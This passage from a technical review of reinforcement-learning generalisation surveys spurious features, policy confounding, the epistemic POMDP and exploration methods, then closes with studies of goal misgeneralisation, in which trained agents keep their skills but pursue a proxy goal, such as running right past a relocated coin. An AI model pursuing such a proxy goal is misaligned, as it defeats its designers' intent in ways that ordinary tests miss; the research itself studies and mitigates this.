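In experiments on the full control problem, where the agent acts over many steps, Song and colleagues found that the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of noise dimensions, so quadrupling that number would about double the gap. Their one-step theory does not predict this growth. They suggest that the many-step problem has a more irregular cost function, which leads gradient descent to worse solutions when there are more noise dimensions.

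Zhang, Ballas and Pineau had earlier looked for a similar effect with real pictures in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They began with simple simulated tasks in which each random seed sets a different starting state. About ten training seeds were enough in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and five for a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. They then built a task from handwritten digits and another from small colour photographs. The agent starts in the middle of a masked picture, uncovers it piece by piece as it moves, and guesses after each move what the picture shows. In both tasks, a gap between training and test scores remained even after training on 10,000 pictures.

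Natural pictures contain many accidental patterns, as this view requires, but they also make the signal more complex, since recognising a photograph is harder than swinging a pendulum. A comparison within Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, separates these effects somewhat better. Agents that received four numbers describing the cart and pole did not overfit, while agents that received images of the same scene clearly did. But the images also made the task harder to learn. In the study's robustness tests, agents using images scored between 16 and 23 points before the experimenters added any noise, compared with 90 to 146 for agents using the four numbers.

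### Why some networks use less of the noise

If the outcome depends on how gradient descent divides the weight, then changing the network should change the outcome, even with the same levels. Song and colleagues tested this by adding linear layers to the policy in their control problem. A product of matrices is itself a single matrix, so the larger network could not represent any new policy. Its gap between training and test performance still shrank, and so did the size of its weights. They describe this as implicit regularisation, meaning that the structure of the network leads training towards simpler solutions without an explicit penalty for complicated ones.

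They next replaced the lists of numbers with synthetic images, one half produced by $f$ and the other by $g_\theta$, and compared the three-layer network, IMPALA and a larger version of IMPALA. The networks ranked in the same order as in CoinRun, with the larger IMPALA best. A memorisation test suggests that the better networks did well because they were less able to memorise noise. Given only the noise half of the images, the three-layer network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA could memorise two but not five. The larger IMPALA could not memorise even two, although it had the most parameters.

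The maze study, by contrast, found that an enlarged network memorised more. Song and colleagues suggest that larger networks may help mainly with observational overfitting, where only the appearance of the levels changes. But network design also matters when the levels themselves differ. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designed for image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored between 9 and 10 out of 10 in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5.

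Many agents have two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and is used only in training. The two often share the layers that extract features from the screen. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this sharing leads agents to pick up clues about which level they are in. Identifying the level helps the critic because future reward depends on what remains in the level, but the actor usually needs less information.

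The paper illustrates this with a factory line, where an agent accepts good parts and rejects faulty ones. To predict the agent's total reward, the critic needs the number of parts left. An actor that shares the critic's features could learn that three parts on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangular part. In Procgen, giving the actor and critic separate layers reduced the information about level identity in the actor's features by 20% and raised it by 35% in the critic's. The separated network also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

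### Correlations that the agent creates

The spurious correlations described so far come from the training levels, but an agent can also create them by always behaving in the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* and treat the Sonic timer as a special case.

Their main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The signal disappears after the start, but a trained agent doesn't need to remember it. It always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one, so it can tell from its location which goal to choose. When Suau and colleagues tested trained agents in a maze with ice in the middle, which made them slip from one route to the other, the agents could no longer choose the right goal.

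The formal definition compares what the agent normally observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(h_t)$ be the part of its history $h_t$ that the agent uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds this summary if, for some history and action $a_t$,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(h_t), a_t) \neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\Phi(h_t)), a_t),$$

or if the probabilities of what comes next differ in the same way. The left side is the reward when the agent reaches those features by following its policy. On the right, "do" means setting the features to the same values by intervention, whatever route the agent took. For an agent at the green goal, the left side is always +1. The right side can be +1 or −1, because an agent placed there might have seen either signal.

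Agents behave the same way in a second environment, Key2Door. The agent collects a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end, but cannot see whether it is carrying the key. In training it always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it learns to infer from its location whether it has the key. It then fails in tests that start it near the door without one.

How much this matters depends on how varied the agent's experience is. Suau and colleagues compared PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from experience gathered by its current policy, with DQN, which also learns from stored experience of older policies. In all three of their environments, PPO's test scores rose at first and then fell as it settled on one route. DQN kept doing well in the tests when it could store 100,000 steps. When it could store only 10,000, its scores in the icy maze also fell, because its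 recent, repetitive behaviour filled the store.

Making behaviour less repetitive helped in some cases. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze but did not solve Key2Door. However, too many random actions change which policy is best, and exploration may be unsafe outside a simulator.

More tasks of the same kind would not have helped in the maze, because the agents had already trained with both signals and the maze has no other tasks. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up on policy confounding, distinguishes this problem from those studied in the usual out-of-distribution tests, which change the rewards, observations or dynamics. With policy confounding, the agent can fail in its own training environment as soon as something pushes it off its usual route.

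### Features that keep too much or too little

An agent that relies on noise may have extracted the right features along with useless ones, or it may never have extracted the right features at all, and how to repair it depends on which happened. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz et al., 2024) separates these cases by dividing the agent into a recognition policy $\rho$, which turns the image into features, and a decision policy $\pi$, which turns the features into an action.

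Regret is the reward the best policy would get minus the reward the agent gets. With $V(\rho, \pi)$ for the expected discounted reward of a pair, the regret of an agent $(\rho_0, \pi_0)$ splits into

$$R^{\text{rec}} = \max_{\rho,\pi} V(\rho,\pi) - \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi), \qquad R^{\text{dec}} = \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi) - V(\rho_0,\pi_0).$$

Recognition regret is the reward that the agent cannot obtain with its features, however well it uses them. Decision regret is the reward it loses by using those features badly. To apply these measures to generalisation, Hüyük and colleagues retrain parts of the agent in the test environment. The improvement from retraining only the decision policy estimates the decision regret, and the further improvement from retraining the features as well estimates the recognition regret.

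The experimenters tried this on small mazes where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. In training, the door was always red in the north, green in the centre and blue in the south. In the test, every door was grey. One agent saw the unaltered maze. For another, they added false doors of the same colour, so the agent could locate the real door only by its colour. They also modified Pong, adding a frame counter and decorative images beside the game. The table shows each agent's regret in the test, on a scale where the total is at most about 1.

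| What the agent saw | What changed in the test | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, unaltered | Door colour | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Maze, real door disguised | Door colour | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Pong without the counter | Decorative images | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Pong counter only | Starting state | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

All these agents had almost no regret in training. The features of the unaltered maze agent and the Pong agent without a counter kept the necessary information, but also irrelevant details that made familiar situations look new. The other two agents' features left out necessary information, and no decision policy could have made up for that. An agent that saw every door as grey, in both training and the test, had no regret.

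A Pong agent that saw everything had a total regret of 0.66 when the starting state changed, and nearly all of it was decision regret. Its features included the game itself, but it had learned to depend on the counter. In such a case, an engineer can keep the part that extracts features and retrain only the part that chooses actions. The method's practical limits are that it requires training in the test environment and that the maze results varied widely between runs.

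### Tests that remove or break a cue

Recent experiments have looked for irrelevant features by changing one cue and observing the agent's behaviour, which is more reliable than using saliency maps. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so its position reveals the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues explain that agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. Their performance falls when experimenters hide the opponent or make it stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. Saliency maps do not make this reliance clear, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which is also consistent with sensible play.

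Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects with their positions and other properties instead of the raw picture. Changes of colour had very little effect on these agents, as one would expect if the colours were noise that the list left out. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. An agent can rely on spurious correlations between objects' positions as well as on background colours.

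Changing a cue during training can also prevent the agent from depending on it. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents pressed buttons using both vision and a sense of their own joint positions. Agents attended more to joint position when the buttons never moved, and significantly more to vision when the buttons moved at random during training. Training scores were lower with moving buttons because the task was harder, so relying on joint position had a real benefit in training.

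The clearest numbers come from a robot that learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. The training set contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should not have, making the book on top fall. It succeeded in 44% of trials, which rose to 84% after the experimenters identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data.

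Another approach is to withhold the spurious features from the policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of Cartpole with four real state features and eight spurious ones, in which the policy receives only the four real ones. The policy cannot learn to rely on the spurious features, but only because the experimenters already knew which ones they were, and in most environments nobody can identify them in advance.

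Learning a model of the world does not stop agents from relying on irrelevant features. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used an artificial environment with a variable that tracks reward without causing it. Ordinary agents did worse when the experimenters interfered with that variable. The worst results came from an agent that had learned a model to predict rewards and practised on its predictions. It failed because the model also contained the false link between the variable and reward. Similarly, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found in 2018 that agents that also learned to predict their environment overfit more when they had few training seeds.

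Some failures on new levels cannot be traced to a particular cue. *Where It Breaks* (November 2026) trained an agent to play Pac-Man from screenshots, using a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The paper reports that the agent fit its training seeds but did less well on held-out ones, and calls this consistent with shortcuts tied to particular maze layouts. It adds that the result does not show which part of the model had memorised the layouts.

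### How this view relates to the shortage of tasks

Garcin and colleagues proved a bound that, like the earlier one by Bertran and colleagues, contains both explanations:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \leq \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is a constant that reflects the range of possible returns. $I(Z;L)$ is the mutual information between the actor's features $Z$ and the level, which measures how much the features reveal about which training level the agent is in. Halving that information lowers the bound as much as doubling the number of levels would. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

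The most common experiment is to train on more levels from the same generator, and the irrelevant-feature and memorisation views lead to the same prediction about it. Extra levels make accidental rules fail more often and make memorising harder, so the gap between training and test performance should shrink under either view. Both views can also explain why image augmentation helped in CoinRun, since it weakens the link between colour and reward and also imitates extra levels.

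The two views lead to different predictions when an experimenter changes the features but not the number of tasks. If only the number of tasks mattered, neither hiding the Sonic scoreboard nor adding noise dimensions to the control problem should have made a difference. The predictions also differ for extra tasks that preserve a spurious correlation, which should not help much if the agent is learning irrelevant features. For example, an agent trained on a thousand more mazes with red doors in the north would still learn to associate red with north.

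But Bertran and colleagues pointed out that removing every irrelevant feature would not rule out memorising, because an agent can also identify a level by its structure. Garcin and colleagues show that even the best possible features may reveal something about the level. In their factory example, some levels have more faulty parts than others, so the right actions alone give a clue to which level the agent is in.

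## The view that training ignores the agent's uncertainty about new tasks

Even an agent with sensible features will misjudge some new levels, and its score then depends on what it does after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues argue that standard training does not prepare agents to respond well to mistakes, because an agent that has mastered its training tasks no longer makes mistakes on them.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in any zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo. It can also read a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otters' enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so map reading earns more reward and training favours it. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the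 windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

The zoo is fully visible in the usual sense, since the map shows where the otters are. But many rules for reading maps fit all the training zoos and give different answers for a new one, and the robot cannot tell which rule is correct. So in practice, the otters' location is hidden from the robot.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state, such as a card player who cannot see the other hands. In their version, the epistemic POMDP, the hidden part is which set of rules governs the world.

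The construction begins with a prior distribution $P(\mathcal{M})$ over the decision processes that the agent might face. Each $\mathcal{M}$ is a complete hypothesis about the whole family of tasks, including those outside the training set. Training provides evidence $D$, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$, which gives the probability of each hypothesis after training. An episode then runs as follows:

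1. Chance draws one hypothesis $\mathcal{M}$ from the posterior, and a starting state from $\mathcal{M}$.
2. The agent sees the state $s$ but not $\mathcal{M}$, and chooses an action $a$.
3. The reward and the next state follow the rules of $\mathcal{M}$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with the same $\mathcal{M}$, until the episode ends.

The full state is thus the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, and only its second part changes during an episode. If $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when $\mathcal{M}$ is true, the central result is

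$$J_{\text{POMDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)}[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)].$$

The right side is the expected test-time reward of $\pi$ given only the training evidence. The best policy for new tasks is therefore the best policy in the epistemic POMDP. The proof is short because both sides average over the same posterior. The result holds only if the prior is right.

The result is useful because it lets known facts about POMDPs be applied. An ordinary decision process always has a best policy that needs no memory and takes a fixed action in each state. In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about the hidden part of the state. The best policy that doesn't use memory may have to choose some actions at random.

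### Guessing the label of a picture

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses one point and has to guess again, up to 20 times. A correct guess ends the episode.

A DQN agent learned to label 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either gave the right label immediately or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. One variant guessed at random after a first mistake, and another tried the labels in order from most to least likely. Both did better than DQN on new pictures. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, where the first guess was always right.

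A case with two labels shows how much the strategy matters. Suppose the evidence gives one label a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. A memoryless agent guesses the likelier label with a fixed probability $q$ each time. If a guess succeeds with probability $q$, the average number of wrong guesses before the first success is $1/q - 1$. The expected number of wrong guesses is then

$$W(q) = 0.8\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right) + 0.2\left(\frac{1}{1-q} - 1\right).$$

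Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/(1-q) = \sqrt{0.8}/\sqrt{0.2} = 2$, so the agent should guess the more likely label two thirds of the time. In general, the best memoryless policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the likelier label, up to 20 tries | 4.0 |
| Guess each label half the time | 1.0 |
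| Guess in proportion to the probabilities (0.8 and 0.2) | 1.0 |
| Guess in proportion to their square roots (2/3 and 1/3) | 0.8 |
| Try the likelier label, then the other | 0.2 |

The first strategy guesses right immediately in 80% of cases and guesses wrong 20 times in each of the other cases. This strategy would be the best one if the agent had only one guess. Ghosh and colleagues think supervised learning can generalise well without taking account of uncertainty because it gets only one guess, while an agent that acts many times cannot.

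### Why generic randomness is not enough

In CoinRun, added randomness helped more than any other standard remedy. This view suggests that it helped because an agent that varies its actions can get out of some of its mistakes. But Ghosh and colleagues proved that randomness can fail badly if it does not depend on what the agent is uncertain about.

Their proof uses a branching path on which the agent repeatedly goes left or right. The goal is at either the far left or the far right, with equal probability, and the agent returns to the top after a failed attempt. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps to it, which succeeds on half of all attempts however long the path is. If the agent also goes the wrong way 10% of the time at every later fork, it reaches the goal on only about one attempt in 350 when there are 50 forks. An agent with no randomness takes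 the same path every time, so it never succeeds if the goal is on the other side.

A policy that is best under nearly every hypothesis can also be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step under hypotheses with a combined probability of 99%, but loses 200 points per step under the remaining one. The action loses about 1 point per step on average, so even an agent that takes it only half the time and otherwise stays put does better.

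In another of their examples, the best memoryless policy takes an action that is not the best under any hypothesis. There are two equally likely worlds and two risky actions, each of which earns 1 point in one world and loses 2 in the other. Doing nothing earns zero. The right risky action would earn more in either world, but an agent that does not know which world it is in should expect to lose points by taking a risky action. Looking through the windows in the zoo example is likewise worthwhile because the agent is uncertain.

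### Training linked policies

Nobody can calculate the true posterior for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. The samples overlap, but their differences lead the policies to disagree in situations where the training levels do not determine the best action.

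LEEP combines the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}.$$

If three policies would always send the agent left and the fourth would always send it right, the combined policy goes each way half the time. A plain average would go left 75% of the time. During training, each policy receives reward on its own levels and a penalty for differing from the combined policy, which discourages strategies that work only on one sample of levels.

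In a comparison on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels and the same total number of steps, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO, with less variation between runs. The difference was clearest on Maze with only 50 training levels, where PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy. LEEP avoided this decline.

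In further comparisons on Maze, four separately trained policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and so did a version that averaged the policies. This suggests that LEEP's advantage comes from more than training several policies. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude approximation to the posterior, and that better approximations may be hard to scale. In their setup, each policy needed its own graphics processor, and memory limits made a larger ensemble impractical.

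### A wider test, and agents that explore when unsure

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) tested LEEP on all 16 Procgen games. After 25 million steps, its average score on new levels was higher than PPO's on only three games (Maze, Heist and BigFish) and lower on the other 13. In some games, LEEP hardly learned. On Miner, it scored 1.9 on its training levels, compared with 11.3 for PPO, so the problem there was not overfitting.

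Ghosh and colleagues had reported only four games, and LEEP was ahead of PPO on all four after 50 million steps in the new comparison too, so this is not quite a failed replication. However, Zisselman and colleagues could not reproduce the published results exactly for some games and used the reported scores instead, which may partly explain the agreement. The wider test does show that LEEP is not a general remedy.

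Zisselman and colleagues accepted the theory but thought random actions were a poor way to resolve uncertainty. In a maze, an agent that moves at random mostly stays near where it started. Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains a separate explorer with memory and rewards it for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the episode. It also trains ten ordinary policies to maximize the task's reward. During a test, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten policies choose it. Otherwise, it follows the explorer for a few steps and then checks the ten policies again.

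This works only if exploration itself generalises, and in Maze it did. With 200 training levels, the explorer's score was only 1.7% lower on new levels than in training, while an agent trained to reach the cheese at the end of the maze scored 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on reward can memorise a particular route, whereas exploring does not depend on where the reward is.

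The table shows some of their scores on new levels. It includes IDAAC, a leading method from the irrelevant-features school, which separates the actor from the critic and trains the actor to ignore spurious features.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
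| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

On Maze, the experimenters also tried taking a random action whenever the policies disagreed, and the score fell to 6.2. The reward-seeking policies were trained in the same way, so this is good evidence that behaviour during the test can make a large difference by itself.

ExpGen's measure of uncertainty needed tuning because the number of policies that had to agree varied from one to eight depending on the game. Its exploration can also be dangerous where a single wrong action is disastrous, so Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding a check that screens out unsafe actions.

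*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* applied the idea to imitation learning, where a network copies human demonstrations. Some demonstrators saw the whole maze, while others saw only the area around the player and had to search. The networks received the full picture in both cases. Networks that copied the searchers did better on new levels of Maze and Heist, although both groups of networks did about equally well on the 200 training levels. The networks that copied the fully informed demonstrators still overfit when given more demonstrations to match the searchers' total number of steps.

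The same experimenters trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes, using demonstrations with only square and star-shaped pegs. When the demonstrators could not see the shape of the hole and had to feel for it, the robot's success rate rose from 20% to 100% with a new plus-shaped peg and from 17% to 96% with an ellipse. These results don't isolate uncertainty as the cause, because the actions of a demonstrator who has to search also depend less on details of the particular task, which should make spurious correlations less of a problem.

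### Learning to adapt during an episode

Exploration is most useful if the agent remembers what it finds. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many tasks and learns how to adapt to a new one from its own experience, without further changes to its network. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who brakes a few times on an unfamiliar track to find out how slippery it is, which loses time at first but helps later. Ghosh and colleagues score an agent on a single episode, so it has less reason to explore than an agent that will play the same task many times.

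Memory alone does not produce this behaviour. Zisselman and colleagues found that adding memory to an ordinary reward-seeking agent made overfitting worse on Maze and Jumper with 200 levels. The agent can use its memory to work out which training level it is in, as Bertran and colleagues' account of speed-running would predict.

In meta-reinforcement learning, the designers specify a distribution of tasks, and uncertainty about the task is part of the problem. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the epistemic POMDP instead assumes one true world, and the agent is uncertain about it only because its data are limited. Meta-learning methods therefore need to be modified before they can solve the epistemic POMDP.

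The same argument has been made about offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Agents there are usually trained to be conservative and avoid behaviour that differs too much from the recordings. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, showed that the best policy instead adjusts to everything the agent has seen since the test began. The debate is still open. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for adaptive policies where agents will keep learning through interaction, but also discusses the case for conservatism.

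Researchers have begun to train language-model agents in this way. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents across several episodes of a task, so that exploring early could lead to higher rewards later, and had them reflect on feedback between attempts. Performance was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agents also generalised better to harder and unseen tasks.

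### Other explanations for the same improvements

Some benefits of exploration may have little to do with uncertainty during the test. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid from one corner, then tested them from a different corner. The agents stored a separate value for every action in every square, so there were no features to learn. An agent that explored only through occasional random moves mastered the training route but did badly from the new corner. An agent that favoured actions it had rarely tried could reliably find the best route from both corners.

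This supports the claim that features are only part of the problem. But the second agent succeeded because it had explored the relevant squares in training, not because it acted cautiously in the test. Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to Procgen with an agent that seeks out situations where its estimates are most uncertain. Its median score on new levels was almost three times that of the earlier method they built on.

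Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) explain such gains through irrelevant features in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. In their example, an agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each starting point has its own background colour, so an agent that always takes the best route can learn to choose its direction by colour. If it also visits the other ends during training, it sees every colour with every direction, so colour and direction are no longer correlated.

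They then began each training episode with a period of exploration and trained the agent only on what followed. In a grid world of four connected rooms, this improved the performance of both DQN and PPO on new tasks, with no added exploration during testing. The evidence from Procgen is weaker. *Explore-Go* (2024) tested the same method there, reported a possible improvement on BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and speculated that its exploring agent was not working well.

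Ensembles may also help by ignoring differences that should not affect the action, such as the angle from which a robot arm approaches its target. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) copied a trained agent's behaviour into several new networks and averaged them. They proved, under strict assumptions, that larger ensembles come closer to ignoring such differences. This could explain why LEEP's four policies beat PPO even without the penalty, but not why averaging those policies worked less well than LEEP's own rule, which gives more weight to policies that differ from the rest.

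Changes to the network can produce large gains without any explicit treatment of uncertainty. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) uses wider networks that process several consecutive frames together. This reduced the average shortfall from the maximum score across Procgen from 0.58 to 0.36, which matched or exceeded the best existing methods. Seeing several frames gives the agent a short memory, so the result is not clear evidence for or against this view.

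### Whether better features could be enough

Ghosh and colleagues say that better representations cannot fully solve the problem, because it lies in the objective the agent is trained to maximise. They allow an exception when a single policy is best under every hypothesis that fits the training evidence, since the agent can then follow that policy without knowing which hypothesis is true. The disagreement with the irrelevant-features view is therefore about how often good features would reveal such a policy.

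In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. An agent might often play well while ignoring details specific to the level, such as the colours of the fish, which vary between levels but do not affect what the player should do. IDAAC scored three times as much as ExpGen in this game. In Maze, however, the right route depends on the layout, so an agent that ignored everything specific to the level could not solve it efficiently.

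Zisselman and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the agent could see its own position in a maze but not the walls or the goal. After training on 128 of these mazes, an agent with memory solved 85% of them. It had learned to recognise each maze from how its movements were blocked, and on new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

The disagreement with those who blame a shortage of tasks is narrower. Both views predict that the gap will shrink as training tasks are added, because more tasks rule out more hypotheses. With enough zoos, the robot would learn to read almost any map, and looking through the windows would no longer be worthwhile. The views differ when the number of tasks is fixed. On Maze, with the same 200 levels, trained exploration clearly beat random actions when the agent was unsure, which should not happen if the shortage of tasks were the whole explanation.

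## The view that wider training can leave wrong goals and unsafe habits in place

Most of the agents described so far played new levels badly. They took wrong turns, hit obstacles or got stuck, and more training levels usually helped. Other agents play new levels skilfully but pursue the wrong goal. More levels from the same source may not correct this, because pursuing the wrong goal earns full reward in all of them. In CoinRun, for example, the coin always lies at the far right, so an agent that runs right earns as much as one that seeks the coin, however many levels the program generates.

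### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more than agents had needed to close the gap between training and test scores. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

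Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent scores badly in a new setting because it keeps its skills but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. For an agent trained to fetch a coin, running right is a proxy goal, which calls for the same behaviour as fetching the coin during training but different behaviour elsewhere. They argue that an agent without the necessary skills can only cause accidents, while one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad situations.

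An in-distribution test cannot detect the problem, because its coins lie on the right, as they did in training. Even a test with moved coins needs careful scoring, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the same amount of training got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coins. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behavior.

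### What the agents had learned instead

In training, the coin lay beside a wall at the end of the level, so the agent might have learned either to run right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by letting the character pass through the wall, and the agent kept running right in all 114 trials. The agent's critic had learned a different proxy goal from its actor, despite training on the same levels. The critic's predictions of future reward were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

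Agents failed in similar ways in other modified Procgen games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

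In a third game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already held.

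Langosco and colleagues also give a definition of goal misgeneralisation that does not rely on an observer's impression. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes in the test: that the agent is heading for some goal, or that it is following fixed responses to what it sees. Averaging over possible goals gives the path a probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and averaging over possible sets of responses gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

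$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed themselves. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 99.99% for paths that led straight to the goal's old position, and about 7% for those that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

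Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and a proxy that accompanies the reward in training but not in the test. Adding levels can therefore replace one kind of failure with another. An agent that has memorised a few levels lacks the skills to handle a new one, whereas a widely trained agent can use its skills there to pursue the wrong goal. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may not learn the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect it to be more likely to do so when the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does.

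### Moving a few of the coins

The CoinRun agent did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of its training levels, and it improved further as that share rose. The improvement required a few levels of a different kind rather than more levels overall.

The training coins may not need to be spread across the whole level. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with the training coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the test levels.

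A similar change was less effective in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained separate agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions in the upper right corner. As the region grew, agents scored better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Why training for average reward can leave a proxy goal in place

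Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may or may not be enough. Here, a revealing level is one where a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can do badly on the intended goal. A maze is usually revealing if the cheese is outside its usual corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the maze is not revealing, because every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese.

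Standard training tries to maximise average reward over the training levels. In practice it stops at a policy that is only close to the best, say within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose that 1 training level in 1,000 is revealing, and that a policy following the proxy goal loses 1 point there and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0 = 0.001.$$

If the tolerance is 0.01, this policy is good enough for training to stop. In a deployment where every level is revealing, it would lose a full point on each level. If revealing levels made up 2% of the training set, the average loss would be 0.02, which is outside the tolerance.

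The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. With $J(\pi, c)$ for expected return as before, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes

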